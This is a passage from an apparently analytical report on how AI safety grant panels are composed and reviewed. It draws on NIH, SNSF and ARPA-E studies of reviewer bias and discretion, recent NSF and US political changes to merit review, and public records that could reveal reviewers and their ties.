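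That result seems to conflict with such low agreement, and with the previous section's evidence that scores predict results poorly. This is partly because an NIH score averages a whole committee's votes after a discussion, so it depends far less on luck than two people's separate opinions do. A sample of 130,000 can also reveal a link too weak to help anyone choose between two similar proposals. Li and Agha studied only funded projects, so they could not compare them with rejected applications.

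### Changing who sits on the panel

If reviewers score some people's work differently, changing the panel should change who wins. The clearest evidence in these studies concerns gender. In a separate report on more than 45,000 applicants for R01 grants, Li found that women ranked half a percentile lower than men with similar qualifications and later results. She estimated that this reduced the number of women who won grants by 0.5% to 3.4%. Having women on the committee weakened the bias.

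The Swiss study had similar results. Male reviewers gave higher marks to men than to women, and female reviewers showed no such pattern, though the difference was small. In Sweden, only 5 of the 55 reviewers were women, too few for Wennerås and Wold to test the question.

Later Swiss research examined the written reviews rather than the scores. In *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review Reports*, Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2025) analysed 39,280 reports from 2016 to 2023, covering 21 disciplines, and found differences by gender and discipline. This matters where a panel mostly weighs outside reviews, as in the EPSRC design. If reviewers in one discipline usually write shorter or cooler reports, a panel used to warmer ones may mistake an ordinary review for a lukewarm one.

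Gender is easier to study than ties between reviewers and applicants because it is usually on record. Half a percentile is a small effect. A funder's network might have a larger effect because its members may have similar training and views on which problems matter, or a smaller one if they disagree with each other as much as other scientists do.

### What carries over to AI safety

None of these studies covered AI safety grants. The NIH and the SNSF have far more applicants and reviewers than any AI safety programme, and some of the studies' results transfer better than others.

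The most obvious difference between NIH and AI safety programmes is the number of reviewers. About 30 people attended an average NIH meeting, and two of them had cited a given applicant. Up to three assigned reviewers read the application first, and then the others discussed it with them and voted, so a biased reviewer had many colleagues who could disagree. A proposal to an AI safety programme may have only two or three reviewers, or one Research Sponsor at the sift. The average bias Li found, less than one percentage point, probably understates how much a close reviewer could affect the decision there.

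Excluding close reviewers is also harder in a small field. The SNSF used 26,829 different reviewers in eight years, who wrote about 1.4 reviews each, and 77% of the reviews came from abroad, so it had plenty of other people to ask when it stopped accepting applicants' suggestions. AI safety has far fewer potential reviewers, and a programme that excluded everybody who had cited an applicant might have to send a proposal about deceptive models to a specialist in aircraft software. Li's estimate of a 2% to 3% loss is for committees whose remaining members are still biomedical scientists with a shared theme. The loss could well be larger in AI safety, although that is a guess.

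The Swiss result on suggested reviewers applies most directly here, since an NSF officer who followed applicants' suggestions would probably get more favourable reviews. The benefit would largely cancel out if every applicant named a friend, but if only well-connected applicants did, they would gain an advantage over the others.

The Swedish result is relevant to the Alignment Project, where AISI excluded each applicant's Research Sponsor from the final panel. A panellist who knew which colleague had coached an applicant might still have shown that colleague the same courtesy. Unlike in the Swedish case, though, a higher score may have been earned, since the weeks of coaching were meant to improve the proposal.

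Li's measure of quality would be hard to copy because it depends on applicants having nearly finished the research before they apply, and a 500-word description of a new idea has no such research behind it. Journal citation databases also cover preprints and blog posts poorly. A funder could count citations of preprints instead, but if most of the people citing them belonged to the reviewers' own small community, the count would reflect that community's preferences.

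The largest gap in these studies is that they all measured reviewers' closeness to applicants but not to the funder. Two people funded by the same foundation are more likely to have met and cited each other, so a funder's network may produce the sort of closeness that Li studied, though this is an inference. Such closeness is also harder to guard against when several funders support the same groups, because reviewers drawn from different funders' contacts would look independent on paper even if both had worked with the applicant for years.

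A single AI safety competition would be too small to reveal a bias like the one Li found at the NIH. If the Alignment Project's 800 applicants split into two equal groups, one close to its reviewers and one not, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about two percentage points between their success rates. The effect Li found was a third of that. Higher scores from reviewers close to the applicant would be easier to detect. If 150 of 800 reviews came from such reviewers, and they were as generous as the Swiss nominees, the gap in average scores would be more than four times what chance would typically produce.

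## Do academics, agency staff, company researchers and foundation staff judge differently?

Suppose four people read a proposal for a test to detect when an AI model is hiding what it knows. A programme officer would ask how the project fits with the others she plans to fund, and a professor would check the experimental design. An engineer at an AI company might know that the test already fails on the newest model. A foundation's grant-maker might remember that the applicant's last project finished a year late. They could all be right, and each may have something to gain or lose from the award.

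### Agency staff

Staff see all the proposals, while a reviewer usually sees only a few. Staff also know what the funder has already paid for, so they can avoid funding the same idea twice. They have an interest in the programme's success and sometimes in their own research. If AISI's scientists sifted the Alignment Project's applications, as seems likely, they were choosing people who might become their collaborators.

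Outside review in the United States began as help for agency staff. In the 1940s, when grant managers at the Office of Naval Research did not fully understand a proposal, they would post it to a colleague and then telephone them. Reviewers later gained power over decisions, partly because of political pressure on the agencies.

ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, gives its programme directors much of the power to choose projects. The directors are technical experts on three-year terms. Each designs a programme, collects outside reviews and recommends projects to the agency's head, who nearly always agrees. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compared the directors' choices with the reviews of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Reviewers scored proposals from 1 to 5, a typical proposal had three reviews,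 and 31% of proposals won funding.

Goldstein and Kearney ranked the proposals in each programme by score and counted the funded projects that would have been rejected if funding had followed the ranking. They did this in three ways, and also estimated how much an extra point raised a proposal's chances of being funded.

| Proposals ranked by | Funded projects the ranking would have rejected | Rise in the chance of funding per extra point |
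|---|---|---|
| Average score | 55% | 19 percentage points |
| Lowest score | 52% | 8 percentage points |
| Highest score | 47% | 17 percentage points |

If the directors had ignored the scores, the figures in the middle column would have been close to 69%. Much of the 55% could be noise rather than evidence of the directors' own tastes. The spread of scores implies that two separate groups of three reviewers would agree at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a success rate of 31%, a second group of outside reviewers would therefore also have replaced about half of the first group's choices.

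The kind of proposal the directors rescued is better evidence of a distinct taste. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal scoring 4, 3 and 2 was about 14 percentage points more likely to win than one scoring 3, 3 and 3, though the averages are equal. Directors responded to a single high score and paid little attention to a low one. This pattern became stronger when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews.

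Directors also favoured proposals that a reviewer had called "creative", even among those with the same average score. If one reviewer in three used the word, the chance of funding rose by about 13 percentage points. This finding is less certain because only 2% of reviews contained the word, and Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, so one might well have stood out by luck.

Among 165 finished projects, those that directors had funded despite low average scores were about as likely as the others to produce a publication, a patent application or a commercial step such as private investment. But the sample is small, and for publications the data are compatible with anything from a 20-percentage-point disadvantage to a 9-point advantage, against a base rate of 45%. The longest-running projects had also started only six years before the data ended, and nobody can know how the proposals the directors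 turned down would have performed.

Kearney invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, and the paper came out of consulting work for a National Academies assessment of the agency. In that assessment, the National Academies judged the directors' independence essential to ARPA-E's success, so the paper and the assessment do not count as separate endorsements of that independence.

Defenders of staff discretion say it is quicker and allows bolder choices. IFP, an American think tank, wants agencies to hire talented programme officers and let them make funding decisions. The ARPA-E results give this some support, but its directors had outside reviews, and applicants' replies to them, when they decided. AISI's Research Sponsors apparently sifted 800 short applications without outside reviews, so an unusual idea needed its one assigned reader to be enthusiastic about it.

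### What has changed at NSF

NSF has also given its programme officers more discretion. Its *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a staff memo of 1 December, cut the minimum from three reviews to two and dropped the written justification that officers had needed for using fewer than three. In rare cases, an NSF employee writes one of the two reviews. The employee must know the subject and have no conflict of interest, but can be the programme officer herself. She could then choose the only outside reviewer, write the other review and recommend the decision.

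The public version of the rule is looser. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), issued a week later, explains that one of the two reviews may be internal. But the sentence NSF added to its rulebook requires "at least two reviewers, which can be conducted internally by NSF staff". Read literally, it allows both reviews to be internal and does not limit the exception to rare cases. NSF probably didn't intend this, since it calls external review a hallmark of its process in the memo.

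Panels lost influence too. They are now optional for awards that the individual reviews support, and they can no longer insist on discussing a proposal that an officer has set aside. NSF also told officers to keep most panel summaries to three to five sentences. In Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, these summaries were among the few things the philanthropic partners were allowed to see, so a partner with the same rights today would learn much less from them.

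NSF said it made the changes because it had lost staff, had a backlog from a 43-day government shutdown, and was struggling to find three willing reviewers. Its mathematics and physical sciences directorate told researchers that the criteria were unchanged and that officers had gained flexibility. That is a fair point, but ARPA-E's results come from experts who overruled two to four outside reviewers, so they don't show what happens when there is only one to overrule.

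### Political appointees

Political appointees are also government staff, but their job is to carry out the president's policies. An executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, has given them a larger role in American grants since 2025. In the part of the December memo about conference grants, NSF noted that award recommendations still needed final approval from its Chief Science Officer, to keep them in line with the order.

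In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed going much further. Political appointees would review grant decisions to check that projects advanced the president's priorities, and would have more authority to override the agencies, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *New Trump Administration Rules on Federal Science Funding*. Vergano (2026), in *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*, reported that the rules would also make grant review opaque. The public sent in nearly 500,000 comments on the proposal.

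The proposal has not taken effect. A stopgap spending law signed in September blocks it, or anything substantially similar, until 11 December 2026 (Akin, *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming*). The White House then considered an executive order that would have let appointees block NIH grants, but reportedly backed away after Senate spending committee chair Susan Collins objected. In mid-November, Congress still had to decide whether to extend the block (Federal News Network, *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned*, 2026).

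Accounts differ on how much the White House already influences NSF's choices. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the White House "is not involved in which proposals get funding", as FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* reports. In October, FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) described federal records in which DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, initiated terminations of NSF grants and the White House flagged awards to cut. Both accounts can be true, because Kratsios was talking about new proposals and the records concern grants that NSF had already made, but the difference matters little to a researcher deciding whether to apply.

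The Week's *Will a new Trump rule kill the US edge in science?* presents arguments from both sides. Michael Kochin argues that appointees answer to the president and Congress, while peer review rewards scientists who play it safe. Carlo Ratti of MIT accepts that researchers follow the herd but thinks political control is far worse, because scientists would drop any project that might be cancelled when the politics changed. Some evidence supports Kochin's complaint about caution, but the ARPA-E study does not support his case for appointees, because the people who overruled reviewers there were specialists in the technology.

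In an NSF programme that a foundation helps fund, the rule would presumably let an appointee turn down a project that the foundation, the reviewers and the programme officer all wanted. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures accepted an observer's role on the understanding that NSF would decide by scientific review.

### Academics

Academics know which methods have failed before and can tell whether a proposed proof could work. They do most of the reviewing at large funders such as the NIH, so the earlier findings that reviewers agree little and favour familiar work are mostly about academics.

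Academic reviewers have a mixed record at predicting results. Li and Agha found that grants with better NIH scores were more productive. Goldstein and Kearney report that Fang and colleagues reanalysed the same grants and found that scores predicted results only near the top of the range. A third team found no link between scores and results at one NIH institute after adjusting for grant size. Academic reviewers also seem to mark down novelty, since more novel proposals received lower scores in the blinded experiment by Boudreau and colleagues.

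Academics may also be poor at judging research's effects outside academia. In *How to evaluate ex ante impact of funding proposals?*, Ma, Luo and colleagues analysed postal reviewers' comments on the impact statements in applications to Science Foundation Ireland. The reviewers, who were probably mostly academics, favoured short-term, tangible benefits, particularly commercial ones. Reviewers with this preference would favour a tool that a hospital could use next year over much AI safety research, which is meant to prevent harm from systems that don't exist yet. Where a call includes a criterion like NSF's "broader impacts", the preference would directly affect the score.

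Academics might mark down their rivals' proposals, but the direct incentive to do so is weak in a large competition. If one of the Alignment Project's 60 winners had dropped out, the grant would have gone to one of the 41 shortlisted applicants who lost. A reviewer among those 41 who scored a rival dishonestly would have gained, on average, about a 2% chance of a grant, and only if that score alone was enough to get the rival rejected. Long-term incentives are probably stronger. An academic whose method goes out of fashion loses students, citations and future grants, so she has a reason to resist a competing approach even when she isn't applying for anything.

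Science Foundation Ireland dealt with rivalry by taking all its academic reviewers from abroad. This works when only researchers in the funder's country can apply. But the Alignment Project funded Bengio's LawZero in Montreal, so a Canadian professor could compete for its money as easily as a British one. A professor in Toronto who has never applied to a British funder may still hold a grant from a co-funder such as Schmidt Sciences or Coefficient Giving. The large studies of review scores did not record such ties.

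Defenders of academic review make a modest case for it. *Restoring the Foundation*, a 2014 American Academy report, concluded that "no better system has been devised". Defenders also argue that it resists corruption and political influence, an argument that has gained force since 2025. No single professor can steer a competition in which hundreds of strangers each score a handful of proposals. The argument is weaker for AI safety, where a programme may draw on a few dozen people who know one another.

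### Company researchers

Staff at the leading AI companies work with models months before anyone else can. They know which safety techniques the companies already use, which ones they tried and abandoned, and whether an outsider's experiment would still be informative about the next generation of models. No other group can supply this knowledge, and without it academics could waste years on a problem that a company has already solved privately.

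Much of what company researchers know is confidential. Suppose an applicant proposes to show that a company's monitoring system misses certain kinds of deception. A reviewer from that company may know that the engineers fixed the flaw last month, or she may just want to avoid bad publicity. In either case she can give a low score and say that she can't fully explain it, and the other panellists can't tell which reason is the real one. Removing her from that proposal still leaves the panel unbalanced if a rival company's employee stays, because the rival would benefit from the bad publicity.

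Reviewers also see ideas before publication. A company with hundreds of engineers could test a promising idea while the applicant was still waiting for a decision, which took about five months in the Alignment Project. This could happen without bad faith, since a reviewer cannot forget a good idea when she returns to her own work. Applicants who fear this may leave their best ideas out of their proposals, giving every reviewer less to judge.

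There is a fair amount of evidence on non-academic reviewers in general. An independent report for UKRI lists using them among the changes to grant review best supported by evidence, including experiments. But "non-academic" covers nurses, patients, civil servants and manufacturers, few of whom review studies of their own employer's products.

Science Foundation Ireland changed its review panels in 2016, which allows a partial comparison. In 2014 and 2015, its Investigators Programme used a panel of academics to judge scientific quality and a mixed panel, including people from outside universities, to judge impact. In 2016, a single all-academic panel judged both (Luo, LSE blog). In *Does the Inclusion of Non-academic Reviewers Make any Difference*, Luo, Ma and Shankar (2021) used 164 review reports from those years to study whether the non-academic reviewers changed what panels discussed.

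The comparison has three problems. The mixed and academic panels sat in different years, with different applicants. The 2016 academics judged impact as well as science, so their comments may have differed from the mixed panel's because they had more to cover in one meeting rather than because they were academics. And a study of what panels wrote can't show whether panel membership changed which proposals won. ARPA-E invited reviewers from universities, industry and government to judge short versions of proposals, which could have provided better evidence, but Goldstein and Kearney's results don't separate the three groups. None of these studies covers company researchers judging AI safety proposals.

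The National Science Board takes the optimistic view. It urged NSF to invite reviews from a wider range of industry, and Julia Phillips, who helped lead the work, said in NSF's announcement that the aim was to draw on the expertise of people in all sectors. A defender could add that leaving companies out also carries a risk in AI safety, because reviewers who have never worked on a leading model may fund research on problems that newer versions no longer have.

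Funders differ in how much they involve companies in reviewing proposals. Amazon partly funded NSF's Fairness in AI programme, which began in 2019, but had no part in selecting the awards. Excluding the company protects applicants who criticise it from hostile scores, but it also loses company reviewers' inside knowledge and leaves open how far the company can shape the topic of the call. The Alignment Project allowed co-funders such as Anthropic to score applications, while the AI Safety Fund planned only to seat company experts on an advisory committee.

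A funder could instead ask company researchers factual questions, such as whether a method would run on current models, and leave the scoring to others. The company researchers would still see unpublished ideas, but a question about one method reveals less than a whole proposal. An evasive answer would also be easier to spot than an unfairly low score.

### Foundation staff and advisers

Foundation staff often know the applicants better than anyone else on a panel. A grant-maker who has supported a small non-profit for three years has read its reports, talked to its staff and seen whether it delivers. Academic reviewers see publications, which many small non-profits produce late or never. Foundations also tend to have an explicit view of which risks matter most and how to reduce them, so their staff can judge whether a well-designed study is worth doing.

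The same view can make them dismissive of work on other risks. A reviewer who believes the main danger comes from highly capable systems deceiving their makers might give a low score to an excellent project on errors in medical AI. Whether this is bias or good judgement depends on the scope of the call for proposals. In a jointly funded programme, the government partner may care a lot about hospitals.

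Foundation staff don't usually compete for the grants and have no products being tested, so the two main worries about academics and company researchers don't apply to them. But they have a stake in their past grants, because if a project they championed wins public money, that seems to confirm they chose well.

Foundation reviewers also have a financial incentive to favour their foundation's regular grantees, and it grows as the foundation's share of the pooled money shrinks. Suppose a foundation contributes a quarter of a programme's budget, as Open Philanthropy planned to do in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but that, unlike Open Philanthropy, it has a vote. If the programme gives $1 million to a group that the foundation would otherwise have supported alone, the foundation in effect pays $250,000 and saves $750,000, which it can spend on something else. This could influence a reviewer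 who isn't consciously thinking about it.

A foundation's reviewer may have useful information about a team the foundation has funded for years, and may be the first to know when it is failing. Li's NIH results make this plausible, because reviewers there were better at judging people whose work they knew. But the reviewer can only vouch for her own grantee, and has no comparable information about applicants she doesn't know. If the panel treats the lack of a reference as a mild warning, newcomers get lower scores even though nobody has criticised them.

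None of the studies described so far compares the scores of foundation staff or their advisers with those of other reviewers. The description of the AI Safety Fund's planned committee doesn't help much, because "experience in grantmaking" could describe a foundation officer, a civil servant or a retired university administrator. The closest evidence comes from ARPA-E, because its programme directors, like foundation staff, had a theory of what mattered and the freedom to fund projects that fit it.

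### When one enthusiast is enough

The four groups' interests matter more under some decision rules than others. ARPA-E's directors leaned towards proposals with one strong supporter. Goldstein and Kearney compare this approach to the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges Explorations, which also relies on strong supporters. IFP recommends trying "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer get a proposal funded even if the others would reject it.

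Suppose a panel has one member from each group and funds proposals that average at least 7 out of 10. If three members give a proposal 5 and the foundation's reviewer gives it 10, the average is 6.25 and the proposal fails. If she can use a golden ticket to fund it anyway, the award rests entirely on her judgement and interests. The ticket would be valuable for a strange idea that only one panellist understands, but it would be just as useful to a foundation officer who wanted to support a grantee that had run out of money, or to a company researcher who wanted outsiders to do her employer's work.

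A funder that wants bold choices could keep the tickets but let reviewers use them only for applicants with no tie to them or their employers. This would have a drawback in AI safety, where the person who understands a strange idea has quite often funded it or worked on it. The funder would also need a list of those ties, and the usual conflict checks collect only some of them.

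## Which public records show who reviewed?

NSF staff can look up reviewers in a database. NSF's *Find Reviewers* instructions explain how to search by expertise, by name or through past proposals, and how to add promising people to a "shopping cart". When project leaders apply for funding, NSF may add their details to its reviewer file and use them to choose future reviewers, according to its *Privacy Act and Public Burden Statements*. Outsiders can't search that file, so they have to reconstruct a panel from records that agencies, funders and reviewers publish for other reasons.

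### The federal database of advisory committees

The nearest thing to a public list of NSF panellists is an online database kept under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress passed the Act to control the outside committees that advise the government, which include NSF's review panels. Agencies report each committee's members, meetings and costs to the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the database. Anyone can download the members of all federal advisory committees from 1997 to 2023, or search for members by committee or agency, according to *Using the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Database* (2025), a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group. The copy in the government's general data catalogue, the GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Database-Complete-Raw*, was last modified in 2016, so it is better to use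 the database itself.

The database should therefore list NSF panellists by name, but a missing name is only weak evidence that someone did not serve. Agencies enter the data themselves, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2016) warned that the service had not validated the entries, that reporting seemed inconsistent, and that agencies did not have to report the members of subcommittees. The names also appear late. When the service wrote that analysis in September 2016, the latest verified data covered a fiscal year that had ended 11 months earlier.

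The panellists for a single competition are very hard to identify, because NSF reports panellists by standing committee. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems involved three computing divisions, each with its own committee. NSF renewed one of these, the Proposal Review Panel for Computer and Network Systems, in a May 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's daily journal. It expected the committee to have about 740 members "across all meetings" and to recommend about $168 million in grants during the year. It budgeted roughly $576 per member, which suggests that most of them attend one short meeting. If all three committees were about this size when the programme ran, its panellists, perhaps a few dozen people, are listed among some two thousand others.

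Proposals for the programme's first round were due in May 2023, so any panels probably met in time to be included in the 2023 data. The second deadline was in January 2024, after the downloadable lists end, so an outsider would have to try the member search instead.

The database also covers only committees, so it should not include reviewers who send NSF written opinions without joining a panel. Some of this programme's reviewers may have worked that way. Now that panels are optional, more of NSF's reviewers could be missing from the public record. Conference and workshop proposals of up to $200,000 no longer need any outside reviewer, according to guidance the University of Utah circulated.

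The law requires a committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". In the renewal notice, NSF described balance in terms of scientific disciplines, institutions and regions, but did not mention how many members came from companies or foundations, or whether any had ties to a co-funder. The Congressional Research Service discussed removing grant-review committees from the database as one option for Congress, which would close off this source. These committees hold more than two-thirds of all federal advisory committee meetings, and about 99.7% of their meetings are closed.

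### Dates without names

NSF posts a separate list of upcoming panel meetings on its *Proposal Review Panels* page. The list gives each meeting's committee, date and contact officer, but not the panellists or the competition. In late November 2026 it included 23 computing meetings for December, all under the same committee name.

NSF lists only upcoming meetings, so an archived copy of the list from 2023 would be needed to look for panels held by the four contact officers for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Even then, it would be uncertain which panels reviewed the programme's proposals, because officers handle several competitions. For example, Deepankar Medhi, a computing officer, was the contact for three meetings in a single week of December 2026, which could have been for three competitions or one large one.

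Anyone following these records over time may find the same committee number used for different groups of reviewers. NSF renamed eight of its review committees from 1 October 2026 after a reorganisation, according to PolicyRisk's *Cyberinfrastructure Review Panel Extended Again*. In the May notice, committee 1185 reviewed proposals on cyberinfrastructure, the shared computers and networks that scientists use. By November, the same number covered computing meetings in general, and the old division-level committees had disappeared from the list of those meetings.

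### NSF's reports on its own reviewing

NSF also sends the National Science Board reports on merit review. NSF still links to them on its *Science and Engineering Indicators* page, where it describes them as containing data on proposals and awards. NSF published the fiscal year 2012 report about seven months after that year ended (NSF, 2013). The report covers 48,613 proposals, and its appendices break down review methods by directorate and give average ratings for each method.

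These reports contain totals rather than names, and a directorate is too large for its totals to reveal anything about one AI safety competition. They can still help show how complete the federal database's list of panellists is. The list covers most of the reviewers if most computing proposals went to panels that year, but not if many went only to people who sent in written reviews.

Committees of Visitors looked more closely at individual decisions. They were groups of outside experts who examined how an NSF programme had handled its proposals. An archived NSF page from 2004 describes visits about every three years to assess the "quality and integrity" of programme operations and matters relating to proposal decisions. A committee could judge whether programme officers had chosen suitable reviewers, but its published report would normally discuss the reviewers as a group.

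A Committee of Visitors is unlikely ever to visit Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. These committees have traditionally reported through the advisory committees of NSF's directorates. NSF renewed the computing directorate's advisory committee in 2024, according to the Federal Register. In June 2025, former members of NSF's "now-dissolved" advisory committees protested against their dissolution in a letter published by NASA Watch (*NSF Advisory Committee letter*, 2025). The list of NSF's federal committees in the May 2026 notice does not include the computing committee. A visit three years after the programme's two rounds would have fallen in 2026 or 2027.

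### What a formal request can obtain

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a US agency for its records. NSF could use the Act's personal privacy exemption to withhold reviewers' names, and could withhold their opinions as internal deliberations before a decision. It already treats reviews as confidential.

NSF's reasons for closing panel meetings differ from its reasons for withholding reviewers' names. In a Federal Register notice, NSF explained that it closes the meetings because proposals contain confidential technical information, financial data such as salaries, and personal information about people associated with the proposals. These reasons protect applicants, and none of them clearly covers reviewers' names.

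A request is more likely to succeed if it asks for less. A list of everyone who sat on the programme's panels, with their employers but without the proposals they read, would not reveal who criticised whom. NSF would also find it awkward to call those names private if it had already reported them to a public database. A request for only the number of reviewers from each sector would raise even fewer privacy concerns, but NSF could decline to count them because American agencies do not have to create new documents to answer a request.

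Britain also has a Freedom of Information Act, which covers UKRI and the government department that AISI belongs to. They normally have 20 working days to reply to a request. They can withhold personal data or information given in confidence, and they can argue that disclosure would discourage frank advice. They can also refuse a request that would take too long to answer, which for UKRI has meant more than 18 hours of work. Sorting the Systemic AI Safety Grants' 150 reviewers into academics, company staff and others should fit within that limit, since it would take about 12 and a half hours at five minutes each.

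Neither country's public records law covers private co-funders. If an Anthropic employee scored applications to the Alignment Project, an outsider could use the law to request the scores AISI received, but not to request records from Anthropic. AISI might refuse on the grounds that releasing the scores would harm Anthropic's commercial interests. The Frontier Model Forum and the Meridian Institute are also private, so nobody can use these laws to make them disclose who judged the AI Safety Fund's proposals. ARIA spends public money, but Parliament exempted it from the UK law.

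### Panel lists and award announcements in Britain

UKRI has committed to publishing its panellists' names, which in principle makes British panels easier to study than NSF's. EPSRC has traditionally posted the results of each of its panel meetings on a site called Grants on the Web, which is a sensible place to start looking for a panel. Some research councils have also published the membership of their peer review colleges. These lists show part of the reviewer pool, but not which members reviewed for a given competition.

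It is less clear whether the commitment applies when UKRI runs a review for another organisation. The AI Security Institute announced the results of the Systemic AI Safety Grants itself, naming 48 leaders of the winning projects but only one judge, the panel's chair. UKRI would be the right body to ask about the other judges, since its staff presumably invited them.

AISI did not name the Alignment Project's reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum's announcement of the AI Safety Fund's open-call winners listed organisations and project titles but named no reviewers or researchers. Such announcements usually come soon after the decisions, long before any list of reviewers is published.

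### Funders that publish more

The NIH publishes the rosters of its review groups online, including those of special emphasis panels, which it assembles for particular topics or sets of applications. It also names the official in charge of each group. A roster lists the group's members, but not which of them read a given application.

The NIH's records are also easier to link to a subject. In May 2026 it announced in the Federal Register (2026) that a special emphasis panel on metabolic-associated liver diseases would meet on 24 June. An outsider could match that title and date to a roster, whereas the NSF's equivalent entry would give only a committee covering all of computing. The NIH's *Committee Management Module (CMM)* describes software that creates the rosters and sends committee data to the federal database automatically.

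The European Commission publishes yearly lists of the outside experts who evaluated proposals for its research programmes, but not who read which proposal. The lists generally cover large parts of a programme, so an outsider who finds an AI safety researcher on one may still not know which competition she judged. The difficulty is much the same with NSF's 740 panellists, though the Commission at least aims to publish its evaluators' names.

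### Records of ties

An outsider who obtains a list of reviewers still needs other records to establish the reviewers' ties to funders and applicants. Most of these records are free, but none is complete.

| Record | What it shows | How late it appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations' grant databases | Recipient, amount and purpose | Often months after the grant | People paid further down the chain, and some private donations |
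| US charities' tax returns | Board members, senior staff and grants | Often more than a year | Grants that a company makes instead of a charity |
| NSF's award search and UKRI's Gateway to Research | Project leader, institution, amount and dates | Usually around the start of the grant | Failed applicants and most informal collaborators |
| Research papers and preprints | Co-authors, employers and acknowledged funders | A year or more after the work began | Work that never appeared, and most friendships |
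| CVs and personal websites | Jobs, grants and sometimes service on panels | Whenever the owner updates them | Anything the owner omits or deletes |
| Company and charity registers, and organisations' own pages | Directors, trustees and listed advisers | Days to months | Unlisted advisers, and people who left before a page changed |

Among these records, only CVs regularly show review work as well as ties. Academics often list "NSF panellist" and a year among their professional duties because it counts as service to their field, but they seldom name the programme.

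Winners of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants are easy to find because NSF asked applicants to begin each project's title with "SLES". NSF also required winners to acknowledge the support of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures in their papers and reports, so a search of acknowledgements would link every winner to the two philanthropies, although neither had a vote on the proposals.

Open Philanthropy's own records would not show this tie, because they list only its grant to NSF, not the researchers who would eventually receive the money. Which record is right depends on what the tie is supposed to measure. A researcher who won one of these grants and later reviews for the foundation may feel grateful to it, but the grant is not evidence that the foundation chose her for her views.

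These records also contain more about some people than about others. Academics have public records of their grants, papers and co-authors. A company researcher may publish little, and her most important tie, her salaried job, takes up one line of a profile that she can edit. A foundation adviser who works by telephone may leave no public record. On a mixed panel, the academics could appear to have the most ties because their careers are the best documented.

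### Why reviewers are anonymous

Funders hide reviewers' names mainly so that reviewers will be frank. A junior researcher may hesitate to call a famous professor's proposal weak if the professor will see her name on the review and could later referee her papers or sit on a hiring committee. Anonymity also protects reviewers from lobbying before a decision and from angry applicants afterwards. Without anonymity, more people might decline to review.

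Reviewers' fear of being identified is stronger in a small field. An AI safety researcher may review someone's proposal one year and apply for a job at that person's organisation the next. A company might also prefer that its researcher not be known for rejecting a proposal from a critic of its products.

A funder that leaves names off individual reviews may still expose its reviewers if it publishes a full list of them. Suppose AISI named all 150 sift reviewers for the Systemic AI Safety Grants, and three of them had read each application. A rejected applicant who knew nothing else would have a 2% chance of guessing right if she picked one name. But if only six of the 150 worked on her subject, and her three reviewers came from those six, picking one of the six would give her a 50% chance. People in a small field are good at this sort of guessing, but they may still punish the wrong person.

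Anonymity doesn't always hold in practice either. The NSF Office of Inspector General (2021) described a case in which someone contacted an NSF panellist after hearing of their service from a third person. The third person had sat on another panel that met at the same time and had recognised the panellist's name on a list in the panel papers. The person who made contact later served on a panel in the same programme.

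Such leaks are a reason to enforce confidentiality, but they also weaken the case for it. If panellists know who else is reviewing and some of them talk, well-connected applicants can learn the names and outsiders can't. A published list would at least give everybody the same information, which matters more in a field where people rely on personal networks than it would at a funder whose reviewers were mostly strangers to one another.

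### The case for naming them afterwards

The main argument for publishing reviewers' names is that a funder cannot credibly be the only judge of its own panels. Conflict checks depend heavily on what reviewers declare, and staff may not notice, for example, that five of eight panellists have held grants from the same foundation. Outsiders could spot this if they had the names. Wennerås and Wold needed a court ruling to document favouritism in Sweden. In a jointly funded programme, a published list would also let each co-funder check whether the others' contacts had dominated the panel.

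Publishing reviewers' names carries risks besides retaliation. The field is so small that almost any competent panel will have ties to somebody, and critics could present ordinary ties as a scandal. Some good reviewers would rather decline to serve than defend a grant they received six years ago. Funders could reduce this risk by publishing their conflict-of-interest rules with the names, so that readers could see which ties the funder had considered and how it had handled them.

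The NIH publishes the rosters of its review committees but forbids applicants to contact members about an application, before or after the review. If an applicant breaks this rule, the NIH can remove the application from immediate review. This is evidence that a large funder can recruit panels without hiding who is on them. It doesn't show whether naming reviewers affects their scores, because there is no matching NIH system with secret rosters to compare. The penalty also deters only people who need the NIH's money, so it wouldn't deter a co-funder's executive who disliked a decision but had no application to lose.

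Funders that find the NIH's approach too open could publish reviewers' names after announcing the awards. This prevents lobbying on pending proposals, but applicants could still retaliate against reviewers. A yearly list protects reviewers more by combining several competitions, but the more it combines, the less anyone can learn about one programme. For a competition the size of the Alignment Project, the better compromise is probably a separate list for each round, published after the awards, that gives each reviewer's employer and any ties to the funders but not the proposals she read. If the final panel had only six or eight members, the funder could list them together with the earlier reviewers.

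A funder that won't publish reviewers' names could still publish counts, such as how many reviewers worked for companies and how many had received money from a co-funder. Outsiders would have to trust the counts, but the funder would have to compile them and might learn something about its own panel.

Any of these policies works best if the funder announces it before inviting reviewers. Reviewers who agreed to serve on the understanding that they would stay anonymous can fairly object to being named later. Some reviewers from the first rounds of these programmes may agree to be named if asked, but others will not, so a complete list for those rounds may never appear.

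## How can a panel's composition be measured from public records?

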